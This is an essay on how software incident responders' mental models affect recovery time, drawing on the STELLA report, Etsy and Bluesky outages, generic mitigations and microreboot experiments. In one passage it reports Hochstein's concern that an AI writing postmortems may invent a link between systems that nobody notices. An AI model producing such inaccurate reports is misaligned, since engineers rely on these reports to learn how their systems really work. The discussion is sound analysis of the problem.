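# Incident responders' mental models and recovery speed in complex software systems

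## Incidents, recovery time and mental models

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service that needs a response, such as a bank's app refusing logins or a search engine taking ten seconds over an answer that normally takes a fraction of one. Incident response is the work of restoring the service for its users. Large services consist of many programs on many machines, and a problem in one part often spreads to others. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports, and sorted them by trigger. Eleven began when usage exceeded some limit, ten with a new release of code or configuration, six with failing hardware or system software, and three with infrastructure changes or routine maintenance. These proportions are only a rough guide, because engineers tend to recall and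 publish their more dramatic failures.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and later in computing, pointed out in ACM Queue in 2019 that people decide when an incident begins and ends. Any figure for how long an incident lasted therefore depends partly on somebody's judgement.

A responder is someone who works to end an incident, often an engineer on call to answer alerts. Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, interviewed the first responders to 20 incidents at Google. They included software engineers, who typically work with one product team, and site reliability engineers, who keep services running and are often on call for several at once. The software engineers tended to turn early to the logs, the running record a program keeps of its activity. The reliability engineers looked first at general signs of health, such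 as error rates and delays, and often opened the logs only if they were still unsure what to do. Larger incidents soon draw in more people, and much of the work is then finding out who knows about the failing part.

### The stages of an incident

Incident response has four stages. Detection is learning from an alert or a complaint that something is wrong. Diagnosis is working out what is causing the failure. Mitigation is any action that ends or reduces the harm to users, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Repair is the later change that removes the underlying fault.

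Not all engineers divide the work this way. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, describe operators who detect a problem, narrow it down to a component, find the root cause, mitigate, and then check that the system is healthy. Chan and Cooper put finding the root cause last, after mitigation, when the work is no longer urgent. If this step comes before mitigation, users have to wait while somebody works out the cause.

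Responders also do not work through the stages in a fixed order. Chan and Cooper found that responders at Google repeated the same steps several times within one incident, trying a mitigation, watching the error rate and investigating again when it did not fall. One engineer in their study asked a teammate to steer traffic away from the failing locations while the cause was still unknown. She then traced the crashes to a new line of code and carried out a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version of its code or configuration. She had the problem under control in less than 20 minutes. Sillito and Kutomi also saw responders mix investigation and action. They count a response as complete once the responders have mitigated the problem and verified the result, even if the defect is still in the code.

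### Time to mitigate

In a hypothetical outage, payments at an online shop start failing at 14:00. An alert reaches the engineer on call at 14:05, and she takes 40 minutes to find the cause. A release that morning made the payment program open a new database connection for every purchase and never close it, so the database ran out of connections as customers arrived that afternoon. She starts a rollback at 14:45, and payments work again by 14:55. Programmers then take a day to write, test and release a corrected version.

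Time to mitigate is the time from the start of an incident until users are no longer harmed. Here it is 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 minutes. Time to repair is a day longer, but that day hardly matters to the shop's customers, because no extra purchase would have gone through if the programmers had finished in an hour. Diagnosis takes up nearly three quarters of the 55 minutes, so it seems the obvious place to save time. If the engineer had needed 20 minutes for it instead of 40, the outage would have lasted 35 minutes. She could also have rolled back the morning's release on suspicion as soon as the alert arrived. If that had worked, the outage would have lasted 15 minutes and the diagnosis could have waited.

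Companies that measure their outages also mostly stop timing at mitigation. Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, describes one such scheme in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*. Azure adds up the time to detect an incident, the time to get the right engineer onto it and the time that engineer takes to mitigate it. Timing starts when customers first feel the effect, even if no alarm has gone off. This matters because detection took ten times as long when customers noticed the outage before monitoring detected it. Azure lists repairs separately, with some due within a week and others long-term.

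Terms for recovery time are inconsistent. Azure calls the last of its three intervals "time to fix", although it can end before anything is fixed. Jennifer Mace, writing for Google in *Generic mitigations* (2020), contrasts "time to fix" with time to mitigate, and wants teams to judge themselves on mitigation rather than the fix. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* uses "time to recovery" for the interval from first customer impact to mitigation, with a target of under 30 minutes. Its "MTTR" is a median, although the "M" usually stands for "mean". Li and colleagues use "mean time to resolution" for an interval that also ends when users have the application back. Two figures with the same label may therefore measure different things. The averages also have statistical problems, which led Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, to call them poorly suited to decisions.

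### Mental models

The shop engineer's actions during her 40 minutes depended on what she already believed about the system. Psychologists and software researchers call these beliefs a mental model, an internal picture that a person uses to explain what a system does and predict what an action will do. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies. Across that literature, mental models vary in accuracy and completeness, change with use, and may rest on false assumptions. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, most participants were students, and many of the programs were in older languages such as Fortran and Pascal. The review is therefore a better source on what mental models are than on how well they work during an outage.

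Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliability, is the closest thing to a standard account of how responders diagnose problems. It describes troubleshooting as a cycle of hypothesis and test. Responders combine the system's measurements and logs with what they know of how the system is built, how it should operate and how it tends to fail, and use these to list possible causes. They then test the causes by looking for further evidence or by changing something in a controlled way and watching the result. They use their mental models both to suggest causes and to predict what a change will do. Responders who don't know the particular system can use general troubleshooting methods instead, though Google's engineers usually find this slower and less effective.

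That knowledge comes in three kinds, and a responder can have one without the others.

Knowledge of structure means knowing what depends on what. In the invented outage, it includes knowing that the payment program needs the database. Sillito and Kutomi describe a real incident in which a configuration change in one system made its calls to a second system fail. The responders noticed that the change and the failures coincided, but they did not understand the configuration or the systems around it, and they stopped pursuing the lead. Hours later a second team recognised the same change as the cause.

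Knowledge of behaviour means knowing what the system does when it runs, above all under load. It includes the system's limits, which engineers often learn by exceeding them. The shop's new release worked well while the morning was quiet, and a diagram of the system would not have shown the engineer that connections would run out at a certain number of purchases. In another of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, a team was monitoring the processors and disks of a group of machines when the machines' outgoing traffic hit a limit nobody knew about.

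Knowledge of a system's history covers what changed and why. An engineer who knows a system's structure but hasn't heard about the morning's release may spend 40 minutes inspecting a healthy database. Google's handbook advises responders to ask what touched the system last, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. The reasons a system behaves as it does are harder to look up than its recent releases. Sillito and Kutomi report a case in which old versions of an application slowly filled the servers' disks. A team member had been running a clean-up script by hand, but after that person left, nobody ran it because nobody else knew about it. The responders considered several other causes, including DNS and suspicious traffic, before they checked the disks.

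Engineers told these stories afterwards, or companies chose to publish them. The stories show that each kind of gap occurs and can mislead responders, but not how many minutes such gaps add to a typical outage.

Research on programmers has mostly dealt with a program's structure and function, or how and why it works. People who run services also draw on knowledge of past failures. Li and colleagues describe an experienced operator's mental model as one of service dependencies, configurations and earlier failures. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* similarly lists an understanding of the whole system and lessons from past incidents as needs for AI agents that are meant to manage services.

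### Above and below the line

Responders with full access to a system still have to rely on mental models, because they can see and change the system only through an interface. The best-known account of this comes from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, in its report on a 2017 workshop. The report draws a horizontal line, called the line of representation, between the system and the people who work on it. Below the line are the code, databases and servers, together with the tools for testing, deploying and monitoring them. Above it are the people who build and run all this, each with a somewhat different mental model. The line itself consists of screens, keyboards and mice, and everything that passes between the two halves passes through it.

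People above the line never see or touch what lies below it. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy at which Cook was a principal, compares the screen to a keyhole and reminds engineers that they never see code run. The shop's engineer saw a rising curve of failed payments and some lines of text about refused connections. She inferred that the database had run out of connections, but a network fault might have produced much the same curve. When she typed the rollback command, she was acting on a prediction about machines she could not observe, and she learned from another curve whether it was right.

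Pilots and power-station operators also work through instruments, but Cook thought software was different in ways that partly help the responder. Engineers can read the source code, query running processes and pull up statistics in near real time. In his view, no other field offers so much detail to someone looking for a fault, although the volume makes the useful part hard to find. Responders have also often designed and written the failing system themselves, which is seldom true of pilots or nurses. And they regularly learn from small failures where their understanding is wrong.

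However, engineers change a large service continually, so a mental model that was right last month may be wrong today. Cook concluded in ACM Queue that a model cannot be both complete and up to date.

Woods' theorem, named after David Woods of Ohio State University, states that as a system becomes more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". Woods gives no measure of complexity or accuracy and no rate for "rapidly", so nobody could derive or check the statement as it stands. It is better read as a plausible generalisation from years of watching experts at work. The theorem concerns a single agent, so several people with different partial models may together cover what none of them covers alone, which is one reason many people join the response to a large incident. It also doesn't specify how accurate a model has to be. The experts whose cases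 came before the SNAFUcatchers workshop began with fragmentary models and corrected them quickly as they worked. To end an outage, a responder needs only to be right about the relevant part of the system, or to have an action available that works even if she is wrong.

As AI writes more software, it has become more pressing to know how much the accuracy of responders' mental models determines how long an outage lasts. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that organisations are aiming for up to a fourfold gain in productivity from AI coding assistants, and argues that human review of code cannot keep up with the volume. In an AI-designed system, one whose structure and code come mainly from AI while people specify and approve, responders would no longer have written the software that is failing, so they would lose one of the advantages that Cook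 counted on.

SNAFUcatchers hold that responders manage a failure only as well as their mental models allow, so operators who understood their systems poorly would take longer to restore them. Mace holds that a team can restore service before anyone fully understands the failure if it has prepared generic mitigations, which are actions such as a rollback or moving traffic elsewhere that work for many different causes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of the investigation and mitigation, while people move on to designing the limits within which those agents act.

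## The view that recovery depends on responders' understanding

The strongest supporters of this view come from resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how people keep complex systems working through events nobody planned for. Much of the interest goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Researchers then began to study closely how operators cope with trouble, and Woods and Cook later joined them. In *Controlling a process we don't understand*, Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer and former software researcher, groups engineers on call for cloud services with anaesthetists and reactor operators. All of them have to control a changing process that is too complex for anyone to understand fully.

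The view therefore holds that responders understand their systems only partly, and that the quality of this understanding largely decides how an incident goes. SNAFUcatchers judge that if engineers stopped looking after large internet services, most would stop working within weeks and all of them within a year.

### Three incidents from the STELLA workshop

The main evidence comes from a workshop that SNAFUcatchers held in New York on 14 and 15 March 2017. About 20 people from the four member organisations attended. The report is named after Stella, a winter storm that stranded the visitors in the city. Each company presented an incident it had chosen, and the others questioned the presenters. The Ohio State researchers, who had already spent weeks observing the companies at work, guided the discussion. They wanted real incidents because experts are usually better at solving problems than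 at describing how they solve them.

In one incident, a group of servers that normally started without trouble became extremely slow to start. On the main server, even listing some files took minutes. The responders examined that server, the other servers and the internal network, and found nothing unusual. They then reconfigured the network so they could start the system from a backup server. This seemed to work until the backup slowed down too, and they began to prepare for a major outage.

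The cause was outside the machines the responders were examining. The main server sent its log messages to Logstash, a program that collects them and passes them on for storage. Logstash had begun accepting messages only intermittently, so unsent messages filled the memory that the main server set aside for outgoing data, and its logging stalled. This would normally have done little harm, but the server also ran Snoopy, a program that recorded every command an operator typed, for compliance and incident reviews. Snoopy held up each command while it wrote a log entry, so with logging stalled, every command hung until a time limit expired. Killing Logstash relieved the blockage, and the main server finished starting.

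SNAFUcatchers note that the responders considered a downstream source only late in the incident. Engineers tend to think of a log as something a server produces, and seldom as something it depends on. A responder who knew that every command passed through Snoopy, and that Snoopy needed the log, could probably have tested for a downstream cause in minutes. Without that knowledge, the natural place to look was the server where the symptoms appeared, but each diagnostic command run there added traffic to the blocked log and made things worse. SNAFUcatchers call this kind of circular dependency a strange loop, and they found one in each of the three incidents. Switching to a backup, a common way to restore service without a diagnosis, failed here, presumably because the backup sent its messages to the same Logstash.

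In another incident, a company's service for building and testing software, which hundreds of its teams used every day, became unresponsive. The responders deleted some dead machines, then shut down everything that was running and restarted the service. It recovered but failed again, and the same steps helped less the next time. Eventually they noticed errors involving the message server, a program that passes jobs between the parts of the service. The outside company that hosted it had just had a capacity problem in the same data centre. The control panel showed the message server as healthy, and the host assured them that nothing was wrong with it. The responders trusted their own reading of the evidence and moved to a new message server, and the service recovered. Restarting had helped only temporarily, and the responders needed a hypothesis about the cause to end the incident.

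The remaining incident, which involved the web server program Apache, was different because the responders knew the source almost at once. To set up a single test server, somebody had changed an installation script so that it fetched the newest version of Apache. The engineers believed that this could affect only the one machine, but an automatic process began to install the new version across several hundred servers, where it failed to start. Restarting Apache worked, but clearing up the effects took several hours, and meanwhile the team had to judge how many more servers it could safely lose. The monitoring tools had also failed, since they depended on Apache. The site barely kept running on a few servers that still had the old version because their automatic updates were broken. A false belief about the system had caused this incident, but a quicker diagnosis would have saved little time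 because the hard part was finding a remedy that was safe to apply.

SNAFUcatchers conclude that the experts' ability to manage an incident was "heavily dependent on the quality of their system representation". They say they inferred this from what the responders typed and discussed. The workshop could not test it. The companies chose their own cases, and in each one the responders contained the problem before it became a full outage. SNAFUcatchers did not look for comparable incidents in which responders with poorer mental models took longer, measure how accurate anyone's model was, or relate accuracy to minutes of downtime. The Logstash incident is good evidence that a gap in knowledge can delay a diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much of the length of an ordinary outage such gaps account for.

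### How responders search for a cause

SNAFUcatchers used command histories and chat records to reconstruct how the responders worked. The responders first looked quickly across the whole system for anything odd and formed hypotheses from what they found. They then tested and dropped several in quick succession. Each intervention also served as an experiment, because if a restart failed to help, the explanation behind it was probably wrong. For this work, the responders preferred basic typed commands to their dashboards, which mostly display data about problems someone has anticipated.

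The responders also considered it much riskier to change anything while the cause was unknown. A responder who has the right remedy but is unsure of the cause may therefore hesitate to use it, which is another way understanding can affect the length of an outage.

Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, found a similar pattern in four incidents donated by members of the same consortium. Grayson read the chat logs and marked each point at which responders proposed a hypothesis, revised their model or intervened, then matched these to the signals from the system. Responders had gaps in their models, which they filled as they worked. Diagnosis was difficult partly because a fault often produced symptoms in a distant part of the system, as it had with Logstash.

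All four incidents involved overload. The automation mostly relieved the immediate load, for example by dropping some of the work, while people more often found extra resources or moved work to a quieter time. Grayson chose these cases because they were difficult, so the findings may not apply to routine incidents. The findings are also limited because chat logs capture only the thoughts that people typed.

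*Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw's (2015) master's thesis at Lund University, examined a single outage in far more detail. The outage took place at Etsy on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, and involved five engineers from infrastructure teams and three from product teams. Allspaw collected their chat transcripts, the alerts, the times of every code change and a record of which graphs each engineer had looked at. He then interviewed the engineers, using prompts to help them remember what they had been thinking.

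At 13:06 reports began to arrive that Etsy's home page was showing every visitor the same list of popular items instead of a personal selection. Twelve minutes later somebody noticed that a request for the data in the page's sidebar was taking far longer than usual. The engineers discussed turning the sidebar off and suspected the part of it that displayed a featured shop. By 13:32 they had traced the errors to requests about one particular shop, which had closed. Four minutes later they found that the home page was requesting the shop's data because the sidebar had a panel of posts from the company's blog, and the shop belonged to an Etsy employee who had written one.

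Etsy normally kept a temporary copy of such data to avoid fetching it again for every visitor, but it did not keep copies of error messages, and a closed shop produced an error. Every page load therefore triggered a full new request. The engineers brought in a colleague who worked on the blog and took the post down. Between 14:00 and 14:15 they turned the sidebar back on without its blog panel, which stayed off overnight while programmers corrected the code.

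The engineers shared five hypotheses during that hour, and Allspaw identified four rules of thumb they used. They looked first for a recent change to the software that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything that might be contributing. They followed whatever idea came to mind most easily, usually because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed code to relieve the problem, they relied more on a colleague's review than on automated tests, and twice they released a change before the tests had finished.

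These rules save time because they leave most possibilities unexamined, and they depend on a responder's mental model to very different degrees. Anybody with a list of recent releases can check for a recent change. At Etsy the trigger was the closing of a shop, which no list of software releases would include, so the engineers had to rely on what they knew about the home page and the blog. Going with the most familiar explanation depends heavily on experience, and it can mislead. Earlier research that Allspaw reviewed describes responders who jump from one idea to the next without pursuing any far enough, and others who settle on one idea and ignore the evidence against it.

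The timeline also gives a rough idea of how much time a better mental model could have saved. About 30 minutes passed between the first reports and the discovery of the blog link, and another 24 to 39 minutes before the sidebar was back. An engineer who had known about the link from the start could have skipped most of the first half hour, but would still have had to get the post taken down and the sidebar safely restored. Even perfect knowledge might therefore have shortened the outage by only about half, though one incident can't show how typical that is.

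### Surprise and dark debt

The STELLA incidents surprised the experts who handled them, mainly because the experts ran into dependencies they hadn't known about. SNAFUcatchers distinguish two degrees of surprise, following the safety researcher Bob Wears. A situational surprise fits what people already believe about how things work. An example would be a disk that fills up sooner than expected, which a better alarm would have caught. A fundamental surprise contradicts a basic belief. Nobody could have set an alarm for it, and people have to revise their mental model before they can make sense of it.

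The report includes an example that comes close to the fundamental kind. One company changed its website as often as twenty times a day through an automatic process that had become very reliable. Routine maintenance then introduced a fault that could have stopped this process. The engineers realised, with some shock, that this was a worse emergency than the website going down, because they relied on the process to quickly release corrections for almost any failure of the site.

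A company can prepare its responders for situational surprises with documentation and practice, but a fundamental surprise requires them to learn something new about the system while it is down. How much preparation can help therefore depends on how common fundamental surprises are. SNAFUcatchers say that software incidents are "frequently" fundamental surprises, but they also describe this kind of surprise as the rarer one, and they give no count.

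One participant in the workshop proposed the term "dark debt" for the weaknesses behind these surprises. Programmers already used "technical debt" for shortcuts they knowingly take to release something sooner, which they can see in the code and remove by rewriting it. Dark debt lies in the interactions between parts, so nobody recognises it when it arises or sees it until an incident exposes it. Snoopy and the server's log were both working as intended, and an engineer inspecting either of them would have found nothing to correct. The weaknesses behind the three STELLA incidents had been present for weeks or months. SNAFUcatchers see the same pattern in ten well-known failures between 2012 and 2016, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital, Facebook and Delta Air Lines.

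SNAFUcatchers expect critics to object that careful design, code review and thorough testing would prevent dark debt. They reply that engineers had already used these methods on the systems that failed. This shows that the methods miss some weaknesses, but not how many they catch, because a failure that never happens leaves no postmortem. Dark debt is also suspiciously easy to identify after a failure, when the connection looks obvious, and SNAFUcatchers themselves warn about this effect of hindsight. Still, if even some failures arise this way, nobody can teach responders beforehand everything they will need to know. The length of an outage would then depend partly on how fast they can learn.

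### Combining what several people know

This learning usually takes several people. In *Synthesis is harder than analysis* (2026) and an earlier post, *The demon of the gaps*, Hochstein attributes this to the way companies divide a large system into components, so that each engineer has to understand only one component and its connections to its neighbours. This works well until a failure crosses component boundaries. Nobody understands the whole system, so the responders have to combine their partial knowledge while the service is down.

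Hochstein thinks that doing this well "can have a huge impact" on time to mitigate, but he says so only of the hardest incidents. Diagnosis and mitigation are easiest when the fault lies within a single component. His claim is narrower than SNAFUcatchers' claim, and therefore more plausible. It does not establish how much of a company's total downtime comes from the hardest incidents.

Bringing people together also has drawbacks. A newcomer to an incident has to find out how the trouble first appeared, what was happening just before, and what the others have examined and tried. Only the people working on the fault can answer, and they have to stop working on it to do so. Without those answers, the newcomer is of little use and may cause further problems. The most expert people tend to arrive late, because the first responders solve the easy problems without them. By then, earlier attempts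 to fix the fault have changed the situation, and the expert has to understand those attempts too.

Delegation also takes effort. In one of the workshop incidents, responders assigned someone to stop the unwanted processes that a faulty program kept starting, and that person wrote a script to do it. This helped, but others had to identify the task, find someone who was free, explain what to do and later check the result. Managers who ask for progress reports add to the responders' work. Companies try to do some of the coordination in advance, for instance by keeping lists of whom to call, and some require their best people to be on site at peak times. SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists which look clear in the office can mislead responders during a real incident.

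Because of these costs, ten people who each know a tenth of what is needed will generally be slower than one person who knows all of it. Having that person available can be a matter of luck. Hochstein observes in another post, *Grappling with contingency*, that how long an incident lasts may vary dramatically with chance events, such as whether somebody on the team has seen the same problem before. If he is right, knowledge matters a great deal, and drawing general conclusions from a handful of incidents is risky.

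### Updating the mental model

A postmortem is a review of what happened in an incident and how people responded. At the workshop companies, one or two people gathered the logs and chat records, interviewed those involved and prepared a timeline. Days or weeks after the incident, from five to more than fifty people met for about an hour. Those attending repeatedly discovered that the system did not work as they had thought.

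The STELLA report qualifies this view, and the qualification is probably its most important on the subject. It quotes a remark that engineers' collective skill "is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately", rather than in having a good model of the system. People quickly recover complex services every day, which by Woods' theorem would be impossible if recovery required a complete and accurate model. Responders need a model good enough for them to know where to start looking, and the ability to correct it fast.

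The workshop participants all agreed that postmortems improve their systems and organisations. They run postmortems themselves, and none of them had measured whether later incidents became shorter. SNAFUcatchers describe several weaknesses in postmortems. The meetings concentrate on technical details and rarely consider staffing or pressure to release quickly. After a very costly failure, they can become staged events at which people avoid certain topics. Few engineers read old postmortems.

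Hochstein worries that AI will weaken this way of learning. In a post published alongside *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, he argues that people find out how well they understand an incident when they try to explain it in writing. He doesn't object to AI gathering the material, but an AI that writes the whole report may invent a connection between two systems, and probably nobody will notice. When an AI suggests a wrong diagnosis during an outage, engineers can tell because the service stays down, but an error in a report has no such visible effect. Hochstein is making a prediction, and he offers no evidence yet that engineers have learned less.

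Research on debugging independently supports the idea that experts get by with partial models. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven professional developers and analysed recordings of five more who livestreamed their programming. The twelve worked on 17 problems over 11 hours. On average, they spent 57% of their time updating their mental model, 12% reproducing the problem, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. In nine of the 17 tasks, a developer tried a fix and then had to return to updating the model.

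The developers worked hard to avoid learning more than they had to. Li and Coblenz call this knowledge avoidance and contrast it with textbook advice to understand the system thoroughly first. One developer was debugging an operating system kernel of more than a million lines and knew less than 5% of it. Reading the code would have taken far too long, so the developer spent 52 minutes finding out which change had introduced the fault and 12 minutes checking whether anybody had already corrected it. The latest version did contain a correction. The twelve developers worked from loose guesses about what might be wrong and kept track of what they did not yet know. None of them stated a formal hypothesis.

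Although the developers avoided unnecessary learning, their task times suggest that familiarity with the code helped. Among the seven whom Li and Coblenz observed directly, those who said they knew at least half of their code took an average of 25 minutes per task and solved all seven of their problems. Those who said they knew less than a fifth took an average of 73 minutes and solved three out of four. The comparison is weak because every developer had a different problem and the kernel fault alone took nearly two and a half hours. Without it, the second average falls to about 49 minutes. Still, the comparison fits one developer's remark that working on other people's code was "a lot more of an archaeology" than working on one's own. Another tried unsuccessfully to have AI write a fix, and said the team did not really know how to handle the code because AI had generated it.

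Li and Coblenz had to arrange the sessions in advance, so these developers were not dealing with emergencies. Hochstein also points out in *Dear researchers* (2026) that debugging aims at repair, whereas incident response aims at mitigation. Responders will undo a recent change on evidence that would not satisfy someone who is debugging. The 57% therefore probably overstates how much of an incident responders have to spend understanding it.

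Hochstein's own example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service began sending requests that each listed fifteen to twenty thousand items. The system opened a separate network connection for each item and ran out of port numbers, which it needs to tell connections apart. It then wrote so many error messages that it ran short of memory, and the operating system shut the program down. So much was failing at once that the engineers could not see where the trouble had started. They restored service by making each new connection from a randomly chosen local address instead of always using the same one, which gave them vastly more combinations of address and port. Jim Calabro, the engineer who wrote the postmortem, called the fix "insane" and said that it ended the outage before anybody had found the root cause. The team removed the fix after finding the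 cause. The engineers did not have a full diagnosis when they made the fix, but they knew that the ports had run out and how addresses and ports work together, and they could hardly have thought of it otherwise.

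## The view that service should be restored before the failure is understood

Bluesky's engineers ended their outage before they found its root cause. Some reliability engineers think responders should do this whenever they can, because waiting for an explanation can prolong an outage they could already end.

In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi analysed, a service was running out of memory, and the responders noticed that the trouble had begun around the time of a configuration change. They could not see how the change would use up memory, so they left it in place and spent several hours studying the memory with special tools. The change was partly to blame, because it had set a time limit too high, which exposed an older defect in code shared by several programs. Afterwards the responders wished they had rolled the change back, which would have ended the outage and pointed them to the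 cause.

Mace thinks it is far easier to build a few broadly useful mitigations than to make diagnosis faster, because if engineers could find faults easily, they mostly would not have introduced them. She gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a team builds a rollback tool once, during office hours, and can use it in many outages, whereas each new fault needs its own diagnosis.

### Recovery-oriented computing

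Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford developed this view in the early 2000s under the name recovery-oriented computing. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that engineers had wrongly assumed they could make failures negligibly rare, predict how a system would fail, and maintain it without mistakes. They cited a survey in which 65% of internet sites had at least one outage visible to customers within six months. At Google, memory faults disabled only about 1% of some 8,000 machines a year, but this was still more than one machine a week. Brown and Patterson concluded that engineers should put more of their effort into recovery, using methods that assume as little as possible about what has gone wrong.

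Patterson and colleagues (2002) set out the programme in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, with five techniques and a case study of each. They regarded faults and operators' mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". In their data from internet sites, operator error was the leading cause of outages.

The Stanford researchers Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) assumed, in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, that nobody can understand a large system in its entirety, because it changes too quickly for any model of it to stay accurate. SNAFUcatchers later started from nearly the same premise and concluded that responders must be able to correct their mental models fast, but the Stanford researchers wanted recovery to depend on such models as little as possible. Their software deliberately broke parts of a system, recorded which other parts then failed, and used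 the resulting map of how failures spread to decide what to restart. *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) reports that restarting a satellite ground station in parts cut its recovery time by a factor of three to four.

The case for concentrating on recovery rests partly on arithmetic. Availability is the fraction of time that a service works:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recover)

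Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 60 minutes to recover. It is down for one hour in every 1,001, or about 8.8 hours a year. If its engineers cut recovery to 6 minutes, it is down for about 53 minutes a year. They could get the same result by making failures ten times rarer and leaving recovery at 60 minutes.

The formula does not show which of these is cheaper. Fox's main practical argument is that engineers can measure recovery time directly, whereas checking a manufacturer's claim that a disk lasts 120 years would mean running many disks for many years. He also thinks customers mind short outages less. In April 2002 the auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes. A six-minute outage every week would have added up to about the same downtime over a year, but would probably never have made the news.

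The arithmetic also depends on cutting the average recovery time, which a few long outages can dominate. If nine outages last 10 minutes each and one lasts 510 minutes, the average is 60 minutes. A mitigation that cuts the nine short outages to one minute each but doesn't work on the long one only lowers the average to about 52 minutes.

The strictest availability targets leave little time for a person to understand a failure. A target of 99.999% allows about five minutes of downtime a year. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, Fox's page about the project, describes this level as unattainable if people must take part in every operational decision. In the hypothetical shop outage, five minutes had already passed when the engineer received the alert.

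### How generic mitigations work

A rollback restores an earlier version that ran well until it was replaced. It works only if the change caused the failure and the team kept the old version and can install it quickly. The old version must also work with whatever the new one left behind. In another of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, a faulty release had written bad data to a cache, a temporary store that programs use to save time. The responder correctly suspected the release and began a rollback, but the bad data was still in the cache, so the old version seemed broken too and he gave up. Some services can also roll back their data, though this may discard whatever users have entered since. Rollbacks are also harder when a release contains more changes.

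A restart returns a program to its starting state, which is usually the state engineers have tested most. It releases memory and connections that the program failed to give up, and it frees parts of the program that are stuck waiting for each other. It also erases whatever the program held in memory, so anything worth keeping must be stored elsewhere. The fix lasts only until the fault builds up again. Restarting the shop's payment program would have closed its unused database connections, and payments would have resumed until new purchases used up the connections again.

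Responders can also move traffic away from a failing location to healthy ones, which engineers call draining. This works only if the service runs in several locations with spare capacity, its users are not tied to one of them, and the fault is local. Mace imagines a team that drains a location because a new release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next location receives the release.

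Failover moves the work to a standby, which needs a current copy of the data and a reliable way to take control. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe, the failover mechanism had a defect the company already knew about and did not work when the system replaced its main database. In another, responders had to manually reconcile more than 900 database entries that had not reached the other copy.

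Responders can switch off the feature that is causing trouble, as Etsy's engineers did with the blog panel. They can also shed load, which means refusing or simplifying some requests so that the rest succeed. A search engine, for example, might search only part of its index. Responders may also block a single user or type of request, or confine it to separate machines. All of these measures require engineers to have decided beforehand which parts of the service are optional and built a way to turn them off. Mace warns that teams who try to invent such a mechanism during an outage will regret it.

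Adding capacity means starting more copies of an overloaded program and sharing the work among them. It helps only if that program is the bottleneck. More copies of the shop's payment program would not have helped, because every copy needed a connection to the same full database.

Responders can use all these mitigations without knowing the cause, but they need some idea whether the failure followed a change, whether it is confined to one place and whether something is overloaded. Mace accepts that this much diagnosis is necessary. It is far less than the engineers in the Logstash incident needed, and a list of recent releases and a few graphs may be enough.

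### The microreboot experiments

In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested how well a service could recover with only this kind of rough knowledge. A microreboot restarts one small component of a program while the rest continues to run. The researchers adapted an auction site modelled on eBay, isolating its components from one another and keeping all important data in separate stores. They then introduced faults while 500 simulated users browsed and bid.

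A program called the recovery manager controlled the restarts. It had a list of the components involved in producing each web page. Whenever a page failed, it added a point to the score of every component on that page's list, and it restarted any component whose score passed a threshold. As long as the errors continued, it went on to restart the component that produced the web pages, then the whole application, then the server program and finally the operating system. It alerted a person only if none of this worked or if the same failure kept coming back. The manager could therefore choose what to restart from a fault's approximate location, without identifying the fault.

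Microreboots of individual components took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and a group of five that had to restart together took 0.8 seconds. Restarting the whole server program took 19 seconds. In one comparison, the researchers introduced three faults ten minutes apart, and 11,752 requests failed with full restarts, compared with 233 with microreboots, a 98% reduction. Most of the site also stayed available during a microreboot.

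At this speed, even a very quick diagnosis may not be worth waiting for. When the researchers delayed recovery in a further experiment, 102 requests failed in the first second, whereas an average microreboot lost only 78. Trying a microreboot therefore lost fewer requests than spending one second deciding whether to try it. Even 49 useless microreboots followed by a successful one would lose about 3,900 requests, slightly fewer than the 3,917 lost in a single full restart. The researchers calculated that a group of 24 such servers could fail 683 times a year, almost twice a day, and still answer 99.9999% of requests.

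The researchers tried 26 kinds of fault. In 19, the service resumed after a microreboot or without any action, though in four of these somebody might still have to correct the database by hand because the fault had entered wrong but plausible values, such as one user's identity in place of another's. Most of the other seven required a restart of the server program or the operating system. This result is not an estimate of the share of real failures that microreboots would end, because the researchers found no systematic published study of faults in such systems and chose the faults on the advice of colleagues in industry.

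The application was also unusually well suited to the method. Candea and colleagues found that the hardest part of converting other applications would be separating their data from their working code. Keeping users' session data on other machines increased the site's response time by 70 to 90%, but only from about 15 to 28 milliseconds. All the faults were within the auction site and the machines it ran on. In the Logstash incident, the blockage was outside the main server, so restarting parts of that server would have been quick but would not have helped.

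### Replacing AI-written components

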